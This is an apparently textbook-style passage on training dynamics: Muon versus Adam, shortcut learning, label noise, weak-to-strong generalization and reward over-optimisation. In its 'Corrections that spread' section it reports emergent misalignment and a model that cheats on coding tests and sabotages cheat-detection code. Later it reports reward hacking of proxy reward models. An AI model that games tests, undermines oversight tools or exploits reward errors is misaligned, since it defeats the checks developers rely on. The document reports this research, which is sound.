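Adam rescales each parameter separately, which works well if a rare fact has parameters of its own. In a neural network, many facts usually share the same weights. Take a 2×2 weight matrix that stores two facts, a common one that supplies 99.9 percent of the gradient and a rare one that supplies the rest:

$$0.999 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.001 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.499 \\ 0.499 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

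All four entries are positive, so their signs form a matrix of ones. This matrix is a multiple of the common fact's pattern and has no component of the rare fact's pattern.

Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate patterns, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to 1. Here the two patterns are the two facts. Their sum at equal strength is

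$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the rare fact gets as large an update as the common one. In practice, Muon approximates the decomposition with a few matrix multiplications and applies it to a running average of the gradient.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different optimisers learn common and rare facts about invented people. The dataset had 32,768 classes. The most common appeared in 196,608 question-and-answer pairs, and each of the 16,384 rarest appeared in six. A language model with 160 million parameters learned the common facts almost perfectly with every optimiser tested. On the rare facts, Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent, and Muon did substantially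 better than Adam.

They also trained the same kind of model on web text, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest. Earlier research had identified the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention as the model's memory. If Muon's advantage comes from storing facts more evenly, it should help most in those matrices and less in the query and key matrices, which select the earlier tokens the model draws on.

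| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key | 3.89 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

The results fit the prediction closely, although ordinary text contains much besides facts, and the held-out loss does not show which tokens improved.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, calculated how fast the loss falls in a simplified memory with a separate direction for every fact. The loss on each fact again falls as 1/(π*t*) under gradient descent, but exponentially under Muon without momentum, at nearly the same rate for every fact. The gap grows with the number of rare facts. If the total share of the *i*-th group of facts is proportional to 1/*i*², reducing the avoidable loss to a tenth of its previous level multiplies the number of steps required by at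 least about 100 for gradient descent, but only by about three for Muon. These figures ignore logarithmic factors and assume that the learning rate suits the length of the run.

The separate directions are an idealisation, but perhaps a reasonable one. Wang and colleagues measured the angles between the internal representations of 3,000 facts in a Llama model and found them close to 90 degrees on average. Developers have adopted Muon quickly, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

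### Shortcuts

An error can also be slow to disappear because another pattern has already removed most of the loss. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in a share *q* of the training photographs. The background is easy to recognise, so the model learns it first and gives the matching kind of bird a probability of *q*. Its residual is then 1 − *q* in the matching photographs and *q* in the others. The average push towards using the bird's shape, which always gives the right answer, is

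$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

Before training, when every prediction was 0.5, this push was 0.5. Learning the background cuts the push to 19 percent of its original size if the background predicts the label correctly 95 percent of the time, and to 0.4 percent if it does so 99.9 percent of the time.

The Waterbirds dataset has almost exactly this structure. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing cut-out birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly and reached 97 percent accuracy on new images with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A large network can memorise the 56 exceptions, and they then produce almost no gradient that would teach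 it to rely on the bird instead of the background.

Memorisation also limits which errors reweighting can correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with extra weight on whichever group currently had the highest loss. With ordinary settings, accuracy in the worst group rose only to 77 percent. Increasing the weight on some training residuals changes little when all of them are close to zero. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevented the network from fitting every image so closely, accuracy in the worst group rose to about 85 percent.

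*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a repair that takes less compute: retraining only the last layer of a trained network on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from about 75 to about 93 percent, so the network must already have represented the bird's shape, even though its last layer relied too much on the background. But someone has to know about the shortcut to assemble the balanced images, and retraining the last layer can't create a feature that the earlier layers lack.

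More data can also lead a network to abandon a shortcut. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) compare learning to compressing the training labels. A complex rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one, but the total is smaller if the rule saves even more bits on the labels. In the bird example, a background that is right 95 percent of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per image. If describing the bird's shape takes 10,000 bits more than describing the background, using the shape gives better compression after about 35,000 images. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched between features in the order that optimal compression predicts. Under the same theory, more data can also make a complex but unreliable cue worth learning, so extra data doesn't always help.

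Shortcuts are often the stronger pattern in the data, so we might expect an optimiser that learns all patterns at the same speed to avoid them. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour indicated the digit 99 percent of the time. Muon did better than two comparable optimisers on digits in the wrong colour, especially early in training.

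But Dragutinović and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a weaker shortcut. They added one bright pixel to every digit image, at a position that revealed the digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for much longer, whereas the one trained with Muon began using the pixel early and ended up depending on it more than on the shape. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than stochastic gradient descent. The two studies are compatible if gradient descent learns the stronger pattern first and Muon learns both together, because colour dominated the images in the first study but the faint pixel did not dominate those in the second.

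### Errors outside the training data

If every training image showed a bird against the background that matched its species, a model that used the bird's shape and one that used the background would reach the same training loss, however many images there were. The gradient is a sum over training cases, so an error on a case that never occurs, such as a bird against a mismatched background, contributes nothing to it. Other details of training would then determine which of the two models it produced.

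Dragutinović and colleagues show this in a small experiment. A network has seven input channels, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels that should all give the same answer for the same number. It is trained on only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output channels. With stochastic gradient descent, the network learns the structure the pairs share and also answers correctly on the other 35. With a simplified version of Muon, it fits the 14 pairs just as well but memorises them one by one, so it fails on the rest.

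Gradient descent does not always do better. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested image and language models on corrupted inputs. Models trained with Muon were more robust than those trained with Adam, and the image models were also more robust than those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted images, such as pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave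 differently on other data. Developers cannot tell which of these models they have by testing only on held-out data from the training distribution.

The same ambiguity can affect which goal an agent learns to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

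When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. The two rules earn different rewards in those levels, so the error affects the reward and training can correct it. This fix only works if someone thinks of the difference between the rules beforehand.

### Corrections that spread

The neural tangent kernel describes how a residual on one input changes the predictions for others. In a large language model, this influence can reach much further than the developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, claiming, for example, that AI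 should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model misaligned, so the code alone did not cause the misalignment. One explanation is that the original data fit the general pattern of an assistant that harms its users, and that fine-tuning strengthened that whole pattern.

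Later work helps to explain why training produces a broad change rather than a narrow one. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models to give bad medical advice. They could confine the misalignment to medicine only by adding a penalty for changes in the model's answers on other subjects. Without that penalty, training favoured the general solution, which reached a lower loss for a given size of parameter change. This resembles the preference for simple patterns described earlier in this section, but here the simple pattern is harmful.

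Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to make the result of one such fine-tuning narrower by changing the learning schedule. No run clearly preserved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on the unrelated test questions, as one would expect if the same parameter shift caused both. Activations from before fine-tuning partly predicted which test questions the model would give misaligned answers to, so the spread of misalignment also depends on what the model had learned earlier.

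Betley and colleagues wrote their harmful examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for the same effect in ordinary training. They used programming tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that a model could pass by cheating, for instance by making a test program exit early with a success code. They first trained the model on documents describing the cheats to make sure it would find them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens unaided.

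Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. Further training on chat conversations made its answers to chat-like questions look safe again, but much of the misbehaviour on longer programming tasks remained.

Changing the instructions worked better. When the training prompt stated that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The rewards were the same with both prompts, which differed only in the context they gave for the cheating.

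## Random and systematic mistakes in the labels

Random mistakes in the labels mostly cancel during training, as other random errors do. If the mistakes have a pattern, the model learns that pattern along with the others in the data.

### How wrong labels move the target

Suppose the true probability that a parcel will be late is *p*, and a faulty database records the opposite outcome for a random share ε of parcels. Under a proper loss, the target becomes

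$$\tilde p = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The flips pull the target towards one half, but it stays on the correct side of one half as long as ε is below that value. With *p* = 0.8 and 30 percent of labels flipped, the target is 0.62. A company that only needs to decide whether to warn the customer still decides correctly, but the predicted probability is 18 points too low, and more data will not correct it. If 60 percent of the labels at one depot are flipped, the target for that depot is 0.44 and the decision reverses.

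When labels are measured quantities, random mistakes that average zero don't change the average the model is trained to predict. Rainy-day deliveries take 40 minutes on average. If the clocks run 4 minutes fast or slow with equal probability, the recorded average is still 40, but the variance rises from 25 to 41, so the company needs about 1.6 times as many records to estimate the average with the same precision. If couriers instead record every rainy delivery as 4 minutes shorter than it was, a model with a rain term learns 36 instead of 40.

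With many possible answers, the right one can survive even when most labels are wrong. Take ten classes and add 20 uniformly random labels to each clean one. On average, two of the 20 are right by luck, so the right class has 3 labels out of 21, or 14.3 percent, and each wrong class has 2, or 9.5 percent. In general, if a share *q* of the labels is wrong and spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes, the right class leads when

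$$1 - q > \frac{q}{K-1}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For ten classes, the limit is 90 percent. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of training data grows, with no special treatment of the noise.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

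Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested this on images in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. With 100 random labels for every clean one, the right class had only 10.9 percent of the labels and each wrong class had 9.9 percent. A network trained on these labels still classified 91 percent of handwritten digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85 percent with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the right class was among the network's top five guesses for 70 percent of images.

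The networks needed more clean labels to reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits as the proportion of random labels grew: about 2,000 with ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. Larger batches also helped, probably because more of the gradients from random labels cancel within each step.

Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common false label was about as frequent as the true one. The results were similar whether or not the more common false labels were digits that networks easily confuse with the true one.

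But in these experiments, the wrong label depended only on the digit, while human mistakes often depend on the particular image. If raters label most sevens correctly but label most badly written sevens as ones, a network that can recognise bad handwriting will learn that mistake, as in the depot where 60 percent of labels flip.

### Memorising wrong labels

The calculations above average over unlimited data. In a finite training set, each image usually has one label, and a large network can fit that label even if it is wrong. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which deep networks learned randomly shuffled labels perfectly but did badly on new images.

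In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed the process in small networks trained on handwritten digits for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones.

| Labels replaced | Best accuracy on new images | Accuracy after 200 epochs | Wrong labels memorised |
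|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96% |

Accuracy peaked between the third and sixth epochs. At epoch 5, with 40 percent of labels wrong, the network gave the true class for 96 percent of the mislabelled training images. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12.

The order makes sense in terms of gradients. The correct label on one image of a seven pushes the parameters in much the same direction as the correct labels on thousands of other sevens, while random wrong labels push in different directions. Once the network fits the shared pattern, the correctly labelled images have almost no residual, so the gradient comes mainly from the mislabelled ones.

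This early phase does not protect against patterned mistakes. In further runs, Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40 percent of every class as the next class in the list. After one epoch, the network predicted the next class for about 19 percent of images, whether or not their labels were wrong. When they replaced every label with a random wrong class, accuracy on new images fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. These labels consistently excluded each image's true class, and the network learned that pattern.

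Even when the mistakes are random, networks can fit the wrong labels before the clean ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They computed each gradient from the whole training set, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the clean ones. The same happened with handwritten digits, so stopping training early may not always help.

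Memorising wrong labels also doesn't necessarily destroy what a network has learned. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on sums with some wrong answers first learned to add and then memorised the wrong answers. By the end they did both almost perfectly. Liu and Lu found that networks trained with 80 percent wrong labels had learned addition, but the weights that stored the wrong labels masked it. Each neuron's weights followed a mixture of waves, and keeping only the strongest wave raised accuracy on new sums to nearly 100 percent. This method requires knowing what form the rule takes, and a more general method recovered less.

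In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for image classifiers. In large networks, moderate label noise left the hidden layers about as informative as clean labels did, and mostly damaged the last layer. If that holds more widely, retraining only the last layer on correct labels, as in the waterbird experiment, could undo much of the harm.

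A network can memorise a wrong label only if the label stays the same from one pass to the next. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) use this in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, where they flip a new random selection of a few labels at every step. They prove that, for an idealised two-layer network whose inputs contain a weak signal and strong noise, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise and fails on new cases, while gradient descent with the random flips learns the signal.

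### Mistakes that cancel in comparisons

A systematic mistake does no harm in a comparison if it affects both sides equally. If couriers on every route press the button two minutes early, the company can still tell which route is faster. But the 4-minute mistake on rainy days does not cancel when the company compares rainy days with dry ones, so rain appears to add 6 minutes instead of 10.

The same applies to a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score another model's outputs. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set it out, the probability that a rater prefers response *A* to response *B* is

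$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r(A) - r(B)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where *r* is the rater's private score. A generous rater who adds the same amount to every response makes the same choices as a strict one, because the amount drops out of the difference.

A bonus that raters give to only some responses does not cancel out when responses are compared. Suppose *A* is worse than *B* by 0.3 but sounds more confident, and raters add 0.5 for confidence. They then prefer *A* 55 percent of the time instead of 43 percent. Collecting a thousand times as many ratings from people with the same habit would only give a more precise estimate of the 55 percent. Raters who favour answers that agree with them would train sycophancy into a model in the same way.

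Afsharrad and colleagues report that their reward models are robust to "systematic shift noise", but their experiment did not test a shift that moves all ratings in the same direction. Ratings ran from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and the researchers moved each corrupted rating up or down one level with equal probability. These errors were random and cancelled out, as expected. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, was 84.6 percent with every rating moved and 84.3 percent with none moved. A rater who always leans towards the first response would move every rating in the same direction. The model they tested could not have adjusted for this bias, because its boundaries between rating levels are symmetric around zero.

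### Mistakes in human preference data

Two studies looked for errors in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of about 160,000 response pairs in which raters marked the more helpful or less harmful response. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the raters' choices with the scores of eight reward models. For about 26 percent of pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the rater.

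The disagreements affected 39 percent of the pairs about harmlessness and 21 percent of those about helpfulness. Three new annotators often rated both responses to a harmlessness question as bad, an option the original raters did not have.

Yeh and colleagues also looked at pairs where the original label conflicted with all eight models and a majority of the new annotators. They classed 64 percent of these labels as plain mistakes. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. The sample was small, with 40 pairs from each level of agreement. When the new annotators disagreed among themselves, it was usually because their tastes or standards differed, and such pairs may have no right answer.

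Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that in 26 percent of pairs, a reward model trained on the same data preferred the response that the rater had rejected. A GPT-4 labeller agreed with the raters on only 34 percent of the pairs that the reward model ranked against them both before and after this training, but on 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model ranked their way both times. We would expect this if many of the labels that the reward model contradicted were scattered mistakes that it had not memorised. However, the reward model had only 435 million parameters and may have failed to learn some valid judgements.

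Revel and colleagues also measured how the reward depended on features of the text. Harmlessness raised it by 2.09 points and eloquence by 0.81, and rewriting responses in a more positive tone often made the model's rewards match the raters' choices less well. Eloquence had already raised the reward by 1.40 points in an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on those choices, so the eloquence bonus did not necessarily come from the raters. Systematic rater error is a plausible source of such preferences, but these results do not isolate its effect.

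### Weak teachers and strong students

The labels can also come from another model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a strong model trains on a weaker model's answers. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model did better than its supervisor and recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

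For squared error, a short argument shows when this must happen. Let *f*\* be the truth, *g* the teacher and *s* the student. Suppose the student can represent the truth and any weighted average of two functions it can represent, and that training finds its closest fit to the teacher. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s - f^*)^2\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[(g - f^*)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(g - s)^2\right].$$

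The student *s* is already the closest fit to the teacher *g*, so moving it towards *f*\* cannot bring it closer. The average of (*g* − *s*)(*s* − *f*\*) is therefore not negative. Expanding the square of *g* − *f*\* then shows that the student's average squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the average squared difference between the two.

Suppose a student model has only a base time and a rain term. If the teacher's labels are randomly 3 minutes too high or too low for each parcel, the teacher's squared error is 9. The student can't reproduce these random errors, so its disagreement with the teacher is also 9 and its error is zero. If the teacher is instead 4 minutes short on every rainy day, the student can copy the mistake exactly, so both the disagreement and the student's gain over the teacher are zero.

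*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee from squared error to differences between probability distributions. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the assumption about weighted averages. They also recommend reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the loss. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.62, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also gives it 0.62, while reverse cross-entropy, used alone, is lowest when the student gives it 1. This recovers the answer that an uncertain teacher favors, but it does not teach the student true probabilities.

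A strong student is usually larger than its teacher and could represent many of the teacher's mistakes, so something other than limited capacity has to stop it from learning them. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, earlier theories rely on the student's greater capacity, stronger penalties on its parameters, or stopping its training early. The paper considers a linear student that has the same capacity as the teacher and is trained to completion without a penalty. Even this student can't copy the teacher exactly, because a limited number of labelled examples does not determine all of its parameters.

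In practice, early stopping may matter most. A language model that already represents whether a review is positive needs only a small change to report it, but it has to learn the teacher's odd mistakes separately. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a version of this for small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, and further training can undo the improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also warns against training too long on weak labels, and supports its theory with experiments on language models.

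The gain also depends on how alike the two models are. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses teachers that rely on shortcuts, such as the background in the bird photographs. The student's gain grows as its features become less similar to the teacher's, and also depends on whether the rare groups make up the same share of both models' training data. A student that easily learns the same shortcut is unlikely to depart from the teacher's answers.

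The more recent *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, argues that plain imitation of weaker models holds a strong model down to their level and can damage abilities it already has. It proposes instead applying the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the strong one. Any mistake that the two weak models share to the same degree should then cancel out, as a generous rater's bonus does.

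### Repairs and what they require

A company can't work out how noisy its labels are from the labels alone. If they record 62 percent of parcels as late, the true rate could be 80 percent with 30 percent of labels flipped, 70 percent with 20 percent flipped, or 62 percent with none flipped. Every method of correcting for the noise therefore needs information or an assumption from outside the labels.

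If the company knows the flip rate, it can solve the first equation of this section for the true probability:

$$p = \frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

With 30 percent flips, this gives (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.8. The formula also works at the depot with 60 percent flips, where (0.44 − 0.6)/(−0.2) is also 0.8. But dividing by 0.4 makes chance errors in the estimate 2.5 times as large, so the company needs about six times as much data. At a flip rate of 50 percent, the labels contain no information and the formula fails.

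A small set of trusted labels can be enough to estimate a systematic mistake. Suppose the company checks 100 rainy-day deliveries against doorbell cameras and finds that the logged times are 4 minutes too short on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The standard error of that average is about 0.2 minutes, so the company can add 4 minutes to every rainy-day record without checking the rest. The trusted set has to cover the cases where the mistake occurs, since checks on dry days alone would not have revealed it.

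Other methods try to find individual wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the common small-loss rule, which treats examples with a consistently low training loss as probably correct. The rule relies on networks learning wrong labels late, so it can't detect a systematic mistake that the network learns early. It can also discard correct labels on difficult cases. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* describes early-learning regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that discourages the network from fitting wrong labels later in training. This method also depends on the early predictions being right.

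Yeh and colleagues built a method that cleans preference data automatically, without new human labels. A Llama model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of comparisons with one trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4. That figure may overstate the benefit, because a GPT-4 judge may share the preferences of the models used in the cleaning. Revel and colleagues found that a GPT-4 labeller and a reward model tended to agree with each other against the raters.

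Extra raters help only if their mistakes are independent. If three raters are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104.$$

If all three raters make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the company can also estimate the error rate without trusted labels. Two independent raters who are each wrong with probability *e* on a yes-or-no question disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so disagreement on 32 percent of cases implies an error rate of 20 percent, provided that they are right more often than not. Two raters who make the same mistakes never disagree, so the formula gives an error rate of zero however often they are wrong.

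## Learning from rewards instead of correct answers

All the methods described so far compare the model's output with a recorded answer, but for many tasks nobody has one to record. An article can be summarised well in many ways, a program can have many working versions, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output, which can come from a person or a program.

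### The policy gradient

Here the model is a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy answers a given prompt with *y*, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. Training raises the expected reward *V*, the sum of π(*y*)*r*(*y*) over all outputs. The slope of π(*y*) equals π(*y*) times the slope of log π(*y*), so the gradient of *V* is an average over the policy's own outputs:

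$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(y) - b\right)\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

Subtracting the constant *b*, called the baseline, does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π(*y*) is zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in gradient estimates from a few samples. The usual choice is the average reward, and the difference between an output's reward and that average is its advantage. Each step raises the probability of sampled outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

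Cross-entropy training also follows the gradient of a log-probability, but at the recorded answer, which the model may never have produced itself. To compare the two, suppose the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers, each with its own logit. The average push on the logit of answer *y* is then

$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - V\right).$$

If the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, and the correct answer has probability *p*, this push is *p*(1 − *p*). With cross-entropy, it is 1 − *p*. The reward signal is therefore half as strong as cross-entropy's at *p* = 0.5 and a thousandth as strong at *p* = 0.001.

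### When every sample contains the same mistake

Many reasoning models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with a small constant added below the line to prevent division by zero. Suppose a model treats 1900 as a leap year and so miscounts the days between two dates. If it makes this mistake in all eight of its sampled answers, all eight rewards are 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The step changes nothing. A finer scale wouldn't help, because a mistake that costs every answer three points also lowers the mean by three points. With the right number of days as a label, cross-entropy would correct the mistake quickly, since every residual would push the same way.

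A correct answer that turns up occasionally is not much better. With a success rate of 0.1 percent and groups of eight, the share of groups that contain a success is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.008,$$

so more than 99 percent of the groups produce no gradient. Groups of 64 would raise the share to about 6 percent, at eight times the cost per group. The same calculation applies to a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time, whose remaining mistakes appear in only 0.8 percent of groups.

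*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the scoring is perfect. One popular variant of GRPO filters out these groups, which saves computation but can't supply a correct answer that the policy never samples.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

When no program can check an answer, developers usually use a reward model to score the policy's outputs. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce outputs the reward model rates highly, including those it rates too highly. Raising the score by exploiting errors in the reward is called reward hacking.

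In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the damage. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

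They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and wrote *d* for its square root. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, samples *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

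with different values of α and β for each method and each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula on data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a penalty for divergence to the reward is a common precaution, but here it only had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

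Simple random error in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. An output that scores *t* above average on the proxy then has a true score that is, on average, above the mean by

$$t \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, and selecting for higher proxy scores still helps. So either the noise had a less convenient distribution or the proxies had another kind of error. Features that the proxies score too highly and the policy can reliably reproduce would be enough to explain the result.

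Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

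Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the permitted divergence and *p* the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, then

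$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The data term comes from the limited number of responses compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, about 2*pM* of them relevant, and the best of *N* normal draws lies at most about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the average. With *p* = 1, a thousand comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million can support 5.4, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38 percent.

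Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-log form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It suggests that developers should let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that limit, the policy can gain nothing more from the data and may begin to exploit the proxy's errors.

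### A small average error and a bad policy

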